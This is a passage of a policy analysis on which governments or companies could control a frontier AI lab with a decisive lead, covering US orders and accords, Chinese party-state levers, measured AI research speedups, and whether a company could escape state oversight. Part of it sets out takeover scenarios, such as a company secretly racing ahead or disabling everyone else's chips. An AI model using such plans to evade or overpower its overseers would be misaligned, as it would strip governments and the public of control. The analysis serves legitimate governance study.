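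A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission has long sued companies for deception when they broke public promises about privacy, and it could try the same here. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which carries an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits alleging that AI companies coordinated to slow development.

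Trump issued two executive orders the same day. In one, he launched an AI chatbot for government services, and in the other, he told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Neither gave the government any power over the companies. In the second order, he also directed officials to draft a legal definition of the new term within 60 days, which could matter if Congress used it to decide which companies a law covers.

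On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

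The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology. That period ends around February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

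Only Congress can give the Force regulatory powers, and its leaders can compel companies only through the offices they already hold. Ferguson's agency, for example, can demand documents and sue. Incident reports would mainly give officials information for deciding when to use an older power, such as an export letter.

Administration officials met with the six companies on December 3 and set dates for parts of the Accord. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make broken promises easier to identify, but the December announcement included no penalties. Anthropic's board and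 OpenAI's Foundation already had safety committees, so the board reviews may change little at the companies nearest the lead.

### Government shareholdings

The US government has much more say over U.S. Steel, where it holds a single "golden share", than over the chipmaker Intel, where it owns about 10 percent. It took the Intel stake in August 2025 in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was due to receive as subsidies anyway. It took no seat on the board and promised to vote with Intel's directors on nearly everything. It had received the U.S. Steel share in June 2025 as a condition of approving Nippon Steel's purchase of the company. That share pays no dividends, but it lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad.

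Some officials have held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the big AI companies, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A stake on Intel's terms would give the government no decision rights. Even half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares would carry only about 25 percent of the general vote because of the founders' Class F share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect most of the board. OpenAI's Foundation would still appoint every director. To control either company, the government would have to change its charter as well as buy shares.

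A golden share could let the government veto actions listed in its terms, such as moving model weights abroad or starting a very large training run. But the government got its golden share in U.S. Steel because a foreign buyer needed its approval, and it lacks that leverage over an American AI company that is not for sale. It could offer contracts, loans, or access to land and electricity in exchange for a share, so a company that needed money would be easier to persuade than one with a decisive lead.

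### Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories

Since the Manhattan Project, the United States has built nuclear weapons under an arrangement between regulation and full government operation. The Energy Department owns the three laboratories that design the weapons, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, but private contractors run them. Sandia's contractor is a subsidiary of Honeywell. The government sets the goals, pays the costs plus a fee and inspects security. The contractor hires and manages the scientists, who are not civil servants and so can earn more than federal pay scales allow.

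The government can also replace the contractor without losing the laboratory. When a new group took over Los Alamos in 2018, most of the staff stayed on under the new employer. An AI project on this model would keep more of its know-how than the seized company in Hallard's scenario. But weapons designers have few other places to do the same work, while AI researchers can join a rival unless the government has taken over the rivals too.

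| Decision right | Nuclear weapons laboratory | AI project on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Government owns the designs; armed forces hold the deployed weapons | Government would own the weights, but contractor staff would handle them daily |
| Compute and facilities | Government owns the site and its supercomputers | Government would own or lease the data centers |
| Direction of research | Government sets goals; scientists choose methods | The same on paper, though automated researchers could outrun official review |
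| Release and use | Only the president can order a weapon's use | Officials would control outside use; the contractor would use the model for research |

The president can leave the design of a bomb to a contractor and keep the decision to launch, because designing a bomb does not involve using it. But an AI system that designs its successor is in use all day inside the laboratory, so the contractor's managers could give it instructions, perhaps including improper ones, long before any official decided whether to release it. Officials would need to supervise its internal use closely, which the contractor-run laboratory arrangement was not designed for.

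*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. It similarly concludes that the Energy Department would probably have to oversee a national project, perhaps through a group of federally funded research centers. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists interviewed doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. They would limit the government's role to general supervision and close checks on security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Several people might have to approve major decisions, as with nuclear weapons, and inspectors would talk directly to researchers instead of relying on managers' reports.

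Compute is the hardest part to pay for. Large cloud companies were expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Under Harris and Harris's proposal, private investors would keep funding the data centers in return for profits from models that are safe to sell, while the government paid for security and oversight. The investors would then have a strong interest in seeing models released. The Energy Department already has links with the companies. In December 2025 it met 24 of them, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, to coordinate its program for using AI in science, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025). That program does not give the department ownership of the companies' models.

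### Arguments over outright nationalization

Harris and Harris base their case mainly on theft. They believe China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that the United States therefore has no real lead until it secures them. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, although courts and companies have confirmed some cases, such as a former Google engineer's theft of AI secrets. But government control does not guarantee protection against spies. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos. Harris and Harris also want better security at private laboratories even if no national project goes ahead, so the danger of theft is a stronger argument for security rules than for ownership.

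They also worry that one person at a company could use a superintelligence without anyone else's approval. They accept that a national project has the same problem, since a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. Transferring ownership to the state would, by itself, only change who needs oversight. The government could reduce the danger by setting up approvals and inspections before the system exists.

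The journalist Spencer Ackerman cares more about who may rule than about who can keep secrets. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls private control of such a dangerous technology a "sovereignty question" and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying for them. Congress could restore the Act's old requisition power, but the government would still have to pay the owners. Ackerman also worries about AI companies embedding themselves in the security state. That concern is a harder problem for the proposal, because nationalization would put their models directly in that state's hands.

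*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, considers what to do if the companies go bust, rather than how to win a race. They argue that models can be very useful to the public and still make little money, because they become outdated within months and cheaper rivals offer much the same. They would move the research into national laboratories and run the compute like a public utility. Pay would follow civil service scales, which could drive away the best researchers, but after a crash fewer companies could outbid the government. The plan fits an industry of near-identical products better than a company with a decisive lead, whose owners would not need a rescue.

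Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, opposes both kinds of nationalization. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas a government that owns shares in AI companies must decide which firms and designs deserve support. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and general regulation. His argument is strong while the leading companies keep overtaking one another, as they did through late 2026. It weakens if one company gains a decisive lead, because that company could stop the competition he relies on. Thierer could reply that government favoritism is one of the most likely ways for a company to get that far ahead.

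### What the companies ask for

The companies often agree that elected governments should have the last word. On the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which argues that democratic governments must "ultimately determine the rules". Under its proposal, the most capable models would have to undergo a federal evaluation before public release. But the evaluators could only recommend changes, and the company could release the model without penalty if they missed their deadline. Congress would have the last word because it could write stricter rules later, but the company would decide on each release.

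Anthropic has backed a draft bill that, according to a hostile account by Ackerman, would let regulators block the release of a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Ackerman objects that this threshold is too high. Such a law would give the government a binding veto, which neither the June order nor the Accord does.

OpenAI's plan goes further on internal use. It would require independent assessors to check regularly how far companies have automated their own research and how they use their strongest models internally, and to report their findings to the government. Officials could then learn of a lead before the company released anything, but would need another law to act on it.

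## Party-state control of Chinese AI companies

If a Chinese company won a decisive lead, its founder and staff would probably hold the weights and direct the research at first, much as they would in California. They would keep that control only while the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party let them. The party and the government work as one system of authority, the party-state, and no independent court can overrule its leaders. Officials in Beijing would first have to find out about the lead, but they could then act without waiting for a new law.

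### Party committees and golden shares

The party's constitution calls for a party organization in any workplace with three or more full party members, and the Company Law requires companies to support its activities. By the official count, about 73 percent of private companies had one at the end of 2017. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the party organization's formal job is to promote party policy and see that the firm obeys the law, and it has no vote on the board. But its members can tell officials what the firm is doing, and officials can pass on their wishes directly through it. After regulators closed a joke app owned by ByteDance in April 2018, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized, promised to strengthen party work, and said he would increase the number of content reviewers from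 6,000 to 10,000.

Chinese officials also use "golden shares", which are usually stakes of about 1 percent that come with a board seat or a veto over content. In April 2021 an investor linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. Regulators have mostly used such shares to police news and video, and a director of a media subsidiary cannot tell the parent company's AI researchers what to build.

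Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI startup, owned nearly 90 percent of the company before he first accepted outside money in June 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* reports that the only exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested directly, got voting rights and may sell when it likes.

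The fund invested around $150 million in DeepSeek at a valuation above $50 billion, which would buy roughly 0.3 percent of the company. It cannot outvote Liang, who kept about 84 percent control, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. The stake may be more useful for getting information, because direct shareholders in a Chinese limited company can inspect its accounts and board resolutions. Mint reports that the fund had at one point planned to lead the round, but nobody has publicly explained why it ended up with such a small stake.

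DeepSeek took more state money in a second round in late 2026, raising nearly $16 billion from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Company records list the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The two carriers also invested through a partnership. DeepSeek has hired a brokerage to prepare for a stock market listing in Shanghai, which would require approval from state regulators.

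### Intelligence, data and registration laws

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help, and people who obstruct them risk up to 15 days' detention or criminal charges. The law does not mention AI models, but an intelligence officer could cite these articles to request a copy of a company's model weights. Chinese officials reply to foreign critics that Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect people's rights. But a company that thought an officer had gone too far could not appeal to an independent judge. No public case shows an agency using the law to obtain an AI model, but outsiders can conclude little from this because the law also requires secrecy.

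Under the Data Security Law of 2021, police and security agencies can demand data for national security purposes, and companies cannot appeal the result of a data security review. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on June 30, 2021, against the wishes of China's internet regulator, which opened a review on July 2 and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app two days later. Didi left the New York exchange the next year and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. In September 2026 the same regulator was examining DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

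Rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Companies apply through the regulator's provincial offices and test the model on a bank of questions, many of them political. Under a 2024 technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore use an unregistered model to automate its own research, and Beijing's registration system would not detect a secret takeoff. Washington's voluntary reviews would not detect one either.

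### Chips

The party-state has more control over the chips. Trump said in 2026 that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted them to develop their own, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. The Cairo Review says that China's latest five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services and for national monitoring and dispatch of compute. State-owned carriers already run many large data centers. Officials could use these tools to give favored companies more chips and disobedient ones fewer, though outsiders cannot see how often they already do so.

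Business Day's *DeepSeek keeps latest AI model under its hat* (2026) reported that DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks of early access to its V4 model but gave Nvidia and AMD none. One analyst thought this was probably part of a government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China, but Reuters, which broke the story, could not determine the reason. DeepSeek may also have wanted a second chip supplier. A US official told Reuters that the company had trained the model on Nvidia's most advanced chips inside China, apparently in violation of US export controls. If so, a Chinese company can obtain compute that neither government planned for it to have.

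### Manus and the limits on travel

In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a company that had tried to leave China. Manus makes an AI agent that relies largely on other companies' models. Its Chinese developer, Butterfly Effect, had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, and Meta announced the purchase, for about $2 billion, in December 2025. China's commerce ministry began assessing the deal on January 8, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus*. In March the authorities barred two co-founders from leaving the country. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced the order to revoke the purchase, as Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported. Meta had already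 completed the deal and built the technology into some of its products.

Meta's purchase of Manus was the first cross-border AI deal that China is publicly confirmed to have undone through its foreign investment review, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026). On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. But Beijing based its authority on where Manus had built the technology, and some of the company's engineers were still in Beijing and Wuhan, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

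A person briefed on China's order blocking Meta's purchase of Manus told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning, because a finished deal is hard to reverse, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta did reverse the deal. Tencent and two other earlier shareholders bought Manus back for $2 billion, and its founders resumed control on September 1, as Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reported. Beijing had barred Meta from owning the company but left the founders to run it. Later that month Manus was hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market, which it had abandoned when it left China, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

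The deal increased officials' fear of losing know-how as well as companies. By May, some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, so the list could include fairly junior researchers. In September the authorities extended the rule to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). A new exit and entry regulation that took effect the same month lets officials stop anyone they suspect of threatening industrial or technological security from leaving, according to The Standard's *China expands overseas travel curbs for top AI talent*.

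The US government has no similar power to keep American engineers in the country. But travel limits don't stop researchers from changing companies, and DeepSeek has lost important staff to Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent. According to CIW, these departures led Liang to accept outside money, because a formal valuation let him offer staff shares with a clear price. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, told CNBC that founders now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". The limits may therefore push ambitious founders to leave before they have built anything Beijing would want to keep.

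### How the party subdued Ant and Alibaba

The best test of how quickly the party can subdue a large company is the suspension of Ant Group's stock market listing in 2020. Ant, a payments and lending company controlled by Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest listing in history. On October 24, Ma told a conference in Shanghai that China's financial regulators were stifling innovation. Ten days later, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, had personally made the decision.

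| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 24, 2020 | Ma criticizes the regulators |
| November 3, 2020 | The Shanghai exchange suspends Ant's listing, two days before trading |
| December 24, 2020 | The antitrust regulator opens an investigation into Alibaba |
| April 10, 2021 | The regulator fines Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) |
| April 12, 2021 | Regulators order Ant to become a financial holding company supervised by the central bank |
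| January 7, 2023 | Ant announces that Ma's share of its votes will fall from over 50 percent to about 6 percent |
| July 7, 2023 | Regulators fine Ant about 7.1 billion yuan (about $985 million) |

Ma hardly appeared in public for three months after the speech and later spent long periods abroad. The fines were a small part of the cost. In July 2023, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of the valuation investors had expected in 2020. Alibaba lost more than $600 billion in market value in the two years after the speech, although strict pandemic controls, a slowing economy and rising interest rates also contributed. Investors became more wary of private Chinese technology companies. Beijing later tried to win them back, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders.

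The party blocked the listing in ten days but took 26 months to get Ma to give up control of Ant. Blocking was easy because the listing was public and needed official permission. A secret training run needs no such permission, and a founder trying to hide one would avoid provoking regulators in public. At the tenfold research speed imagined earlier, ten days would bring roughly three months of progress at the old pace, and 26 months almost 22 years. The regulators never tried to run Ant's software or direct its engineers, so the episode shows that the party can stop a company and force its owner to give up control, but not that it could operate a frontier AI laboratory.

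### Steering or command

One view is that Beijing already controls Chinese AI companies and would gain little by seizing them. The Cairo Review calls the arrangement "state steering". Officials can use reviews, data rules, procurement, chips and informal instructions to get a private company to serve national goals without changing its ownership. The cases of Ant and Manus support this view. But most of these tools work by forbidding or rewarding something, which is less effective when officials want a company to discover something they cannot describe in advance.

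On the other view, Beijing holds back because direct control would drive out the people and methods that produce the lead. The Cairo Review makes this argument too. Leading laboratories need elite engineers, open exchange with other researchers and freedom to experiment, and a laboratory that answered mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind even with plenty of state compute. Chinese officials have shown some awareness of the problem. A 2025 law promises to protect private companies, and planning documents encourage better pay and movement between companies and research institutes.

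Hallard makes a similar case against seizing an American company, but researchers there can threaten to join a rival. In China the party has authority over every rival, and a researcher on the travel list cannot easily go abroad. Staff could still quit, or stay and contribute little. Liang would be harder to replace than Ma was at Ant, because much of DeepSeek's work depends on his research judgment.

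Both sides accept that the party could take over a company, but they disagree about how much it would lose by doing so. A large lead or automated research would make that loss easier to bear, as it would for Washington. Beijing's current restraint is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead.

The Cairo Review's list of conditions that might push Beijing to tighten control further includes an indispensable laboratory that resists guidance, a war or crisis over Taiwan, and an American breakthrough while China still depends on private firms. Even then, it expects officials to begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and more party officials inside the company. The scenario *AI 2027* describes a faster move, with China merging its companies' research into one project.

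### Who would give the orders

Xi would probably make the final decision. He leads the party and the military, and chairs the party commissions on national security and cyberspace. Formally, he shares power with the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, which he leads and has filled with allies. Several agencies below them could also claim authority. The planning agency can block deals and shape the supply of compute, the internet regulator controls public releases, and the Ministry of State Security could demand companies' help under the intelligence law.

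Chinese agencies don't always act quickly together. The planning agency, the commerce ministry and the antitrust regulator all examined the Manus deal, and the order came 109 days after the commerce ministry announced its assessment. A company with a decisive lead would keep running its model while the agencies argued, though they might move faster if Xi considered the matter urgent, as they did with Ant.

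The military answers to the party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The military would want any model that could plan operations or find weaknesses in enemy networks. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, but a US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The official's evidence is not public. Whoever got the model, the party's leaders would have strong reasons not to let generals or intelligence officers keep sole access, because those officers could also use a secret advantage over foreign states against rivals at home.

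Local governments also own stakes in AI companies. In March 2025, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops AI models. Local officials want jobs, tax revenue and a famous company, and can offer land, electricity and subsidies in return. They might protect a local company from a merger or delay reporting bad news about it, but they could not openly refuse an order from Xi, who can replace them.

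Outsiders do not know whether Beijing has a plan for a decisive lead, or whether any agency already has a copy of an unreleased model. The full list of people who need permission to travel is not public, and neither are most instructions that officials give companies by phone or in meetings. The role of DeepSeek's party organization, if it has one, is also unclear. Xi's staff might understand a model's importance later than its developers did. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model and a week before the model shook American stock markets. Senior officials had noticed the company by then, but the invitation does not show that they understood its research.

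The party-state's clearest advantages over Washington are in custody of model weights and in keeping researchers in the country. Neither government directs research day to day.

| Decision right | Chinese company | American company |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | Company holds them; intelligence agencies could demand a copy with little risk of a court stopping them | Company holds them; no law clearly lets officials demand a copy |
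| Control of the compute | Officials can restrict foreign chips and direct state-owned data centers | Officials can buy priority use of chips |
| Direction of the research | Founder decides, under pressure from officials who can limit staff travel | Company decides |
| Authority over release and use | Public services must register; internal research is exempt | Reviews are voluntary, but an export letter can stop sales |

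### What happens when a company publishes the weights

Neither Beijing nor Washington can take back model weights that a company has published. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a license that lets anyone run, change and sell it. By February 2026, users had downloaded DeepSeek's models more than 75 million times from Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, according to Business Day. If Beijing ordered DeepSeek to shut down, copies of its models would keep running on other people's computers. By contrast, Washington could stop Anthropic's models with one letter in June because the public could reach them only through servers that Anthropic could switch off.

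A company that publishes a model gives up custody of it and most authority over its use, but keeps its chips, its know-how and any newer, unreleased models. A published model could still help its developer, but could hardly give it a decisive lead, since rivals with enough chips could run the model too. A Chinese company aiming for such a lead would have to keep its best model private. Beijing could also order it to do so. In 2020 Beijing added TikTok-style recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export license, and it could add model weights. So far, Chinese rules have mostly applied to public online services in China and not to publishing weights abroad, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

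DeepSeek itself took a step in this direction on December 3, 2026. Under its new policy, it will compare each model with the best open and closed ones on cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It may publish a model after standard checks if the model trails the best open ones, but a model that matches or beats them needs approval from an internal ethics committee. If a model matches the best closed systems in any of the four areas, DeepSeek must show an adequate margin of safety before publishing the weights, according to Inc. Russia. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website does not include permission to publish the weights. DeepSeek will also test models with its online filters switched off, since anyone who downloads the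 weights can run the model without them.

DeepSeek has not yet withheld any model under the policy, and nobody has reported that officials ordered it. A model with a decisive lead would fall into the strictest category. If DeepSeek kept the weights on its own servers, Liang could restrict or switch off the model, and Beijing could order him to.

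## Whether a company with automated research could escape its government

Every power that Washington and Beijing hold over AI companies takes time to use. A company whose research had sped up enough might use that time to move out of its government's reach, so that officials still had legal authority over it but could no longer stop it. A company with a decisive advantage has already got that far, by definition. The open question is whether a company could get from an ordinary lead to a decisive one while its government still had the means to step in. The argument that it could has four premises:

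1. The company's research speeds up sharply, and outsiders cannot see it.
2. The government learns late and acts slowly.
3. The company turns its lead into money, influence or force before the government acts.
4. The company's need for electricity, chips, buildings and people whom the police can arrest does not stop it.

All four have to hold. They are also linked, because the faster the research runs, the further the company gets before officials react.

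### How fast research ran in 2026

The tenfold speed in the earlier examples is a common assumption. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* gives it as an example of what might happen once AI could fully automate AI research, but applies it only to software progress, meaning better training methods, better data and every other improvement except more compute. The presentation also estimates that software had driven about half of all AI progress over the previous five years. If software progress ran ten times as fast and compute kept growing at its old rate, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast (half of 10 plus half of 1).

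Measured speeds are much lower, although the estimates rose during the autumn. With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a technical document that includes safety tests. Mowshowitz recalls that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's November estimate was the first to reach about two, because METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

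Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly use tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate progress on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look fast by comparison. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speedup to AI.

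Going from a twofold to a tenfold gain would require AI to take over nearly all of the work. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, one reader argued that if half of a company's work is not coding and cannot be sped up, even instant coding can only double output. By the same reasoning, a tenfold gain is possible only if people hold up no more than a tenth of the work. Expensive experiments and the need to retrain each model from scratch could also slow progress. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review, and Anthropic removed that part of the analysis from the public report.

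### What outsiders could see

Most people outside Anthropic could not have noticed the acceleration. Between July and October, the company finished training three models that it had not released when METR finished its review, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at the released models could reasonably argue that the pace jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise stayed the same. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged that outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge the pace because most research happens inside the companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

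A company can also misjudge its own progress toward automated research. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A government that relied on a company's reports could therefore learn of such progress late, even if the company was honest.

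The best objection to the secrecy premise is that a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute has to sell its models and keep its investors informed. Investors could sue Anthropic if it hid an important risk, so in October it disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month. Cloud providers, employees and foreign spies might also notice a sudden change. Google and Meta could stay quiet for longer because their other businesses make large profits.

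### What 18, 55 and 120 days would hold

Three examples suggest how much research a company could do while its government acts. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 for 18 days, Truman's government held the steel mills for 55 days, and the Super Intelligence Force gave itself 120 days to work out a policy.

| Real period | Progress at 2 times the old pace | At 5.5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
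| 18 days | 36 days | 3 months | 6 months |
| 55 days | 3.6 months | 10 months | 1.5 years |
| 120 days | 8 months | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |

Of these periods, only the 120 days measure how long officials expect to think before they decide. In the first two, the government had already acted, and any progress made during a seizure like that of the steel mills would belong to the government.

None of them measures the delay between noticing a danger and acting on it, which varied widely in 2026. Commerce sent its letter three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. But 56 days passed between the announcement of Mythos on April 7 and the June executive order it prompted, and companies could ignore the order.

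The table also overstates the company's gain, because rivals would also be making progress. Suppose rivals work at twice the old pace and the leader at ten times. The leader gains eight days on them every day, and adds a year to its lead in 46 days. If the leader works at only three times the old pace, the same gain takes a whole year. A government that needs two months to respond would be too late in the first case but would have plenty of time in the second.

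Governments are slow mainly at writing rules. Amodei considers them far too slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but they can issue emergency orders within hours. Learning too late about a major training run might make their response harsher, since The Cairo Review lists this among the events that could push Washington toward much tighter control.

A government could act quickly and still forbid the wrong thing, because officials would first have to find out what the company was doing internally. Learning late is therefore a more serious problem than acting slowly.

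### Turning a lead into power

Research progress gives a company no power over its government until the company uses it, and the obvious first use is making money. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing eightfold a year, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. At that rate, a company with $100 billion in annual revenue would have $6.4 trillion after two years and $51 trillion after three, which is more than the whole US economy produces. Customers could not pay that much unless the economy grew enormously.

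Tom Davidson's Forethought paper *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) considers how one economy might outgrow all the others. Rich countries have normally grown at roughly steady rates, and a country that grows as fast as the others keeps the same share of world output. But if AI and robots could do nearly all the work, a country could reinvest its output in more of them, and its growth would speed up as its economy got bigger. The largest economy would then grow fastest, and its share could rise toward 100% of world output without conquest.

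Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If an economy of size 1 starts out growing at 10 percent a year, one of size 2 starts out at 20 percent.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 to 1 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 to 1 |

If both had grown at the same steady rate, the ratio would have stayed at 2 to 1. The formula also gives the larger economy infinite output after five years, so it can hold only for a limited period, before something runs short.

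Critics of this kind of argument say shortages would come early. The leading economy would need land, minerals and energy that belong to others, and the owners could take a share of the growth by raising their prices. Other countries could copy the technology, as poorer countries have often done. They could also refuse to trade or threaten war once they saw where the trend led.

The argument is weaker for a company than for a country. A company with $100 billion in revenue accounts for less than 0.1 percent of world output. If larger economies grow faster, the company starts at a disadvantage that only better technology could make up for. It also pays taxes, keeps its money in banks that obey court orders and relies on the state's courts to enforce its contracts. As it grew, its home government would grow richer too, and if the company helped its country outgrow the rest of the world, that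 government would become more powerful than any other.

A company might escape its government faster by force than with money. The Information reported that Altman described to his staff a scenario in which one company disables everyone else's chips. A company could hardly do this unnoticed, and its government would learn from the attack how strong the model was and have an urgent reason to act. The company would therefore have to disable the government's ability to respond at the same moment. It would probably have only one attempt, with a plan it could not have fully tested.

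A company with automated research faces a conflict between hiding its lead and using it, because selling products, buying up industries and attacking rivals all reveal what it can do. A long period of secret research would help it only if it could then gain power very quickly, but factories, power plants and customers' habits all change much more slowly than software.

### Electricity, chips and arrest

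A large data center uses as much electricity as a small city, so the local utility knows where it is. The police can find the company's chief executive. Officials can stop a model by having the power cut, even if they don't understand the model. Even a company that wanted to keep growing quietly would need its government. The Cairo Review says laboratories need state support for chips, power, permits, procurement and access to foreign markets, among other things.

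An argument that the company could escape has to explain why officials would not use their power to stop it. They might be unwilling to accept the consequences. Even when Trump banned Claude, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A company whose research ran at ten times the old pace would make five years of progress in that time. Cutting off a more widely used model might also stop work in hospitals, banks and the armed forces, and foreign rivals would gain on the United States in the meantime. Officials who expected all this might keep waiting for better evidence.

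A government that hesitates to restrain a company can still change its mind, and the company could not know in advance what would make it do so, though open defiance would be the most likely trigger. As long as the company depends on a power grid, a chip supplier and a few hundred people in one country, it stays free only while officials tolerate its behavior. This physical dependence is the best objection to the claim that a company could escape its government, at least until the company has robots that can build and defend its equipment, or facilities its government cannot reach.

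### Capturing the government instead

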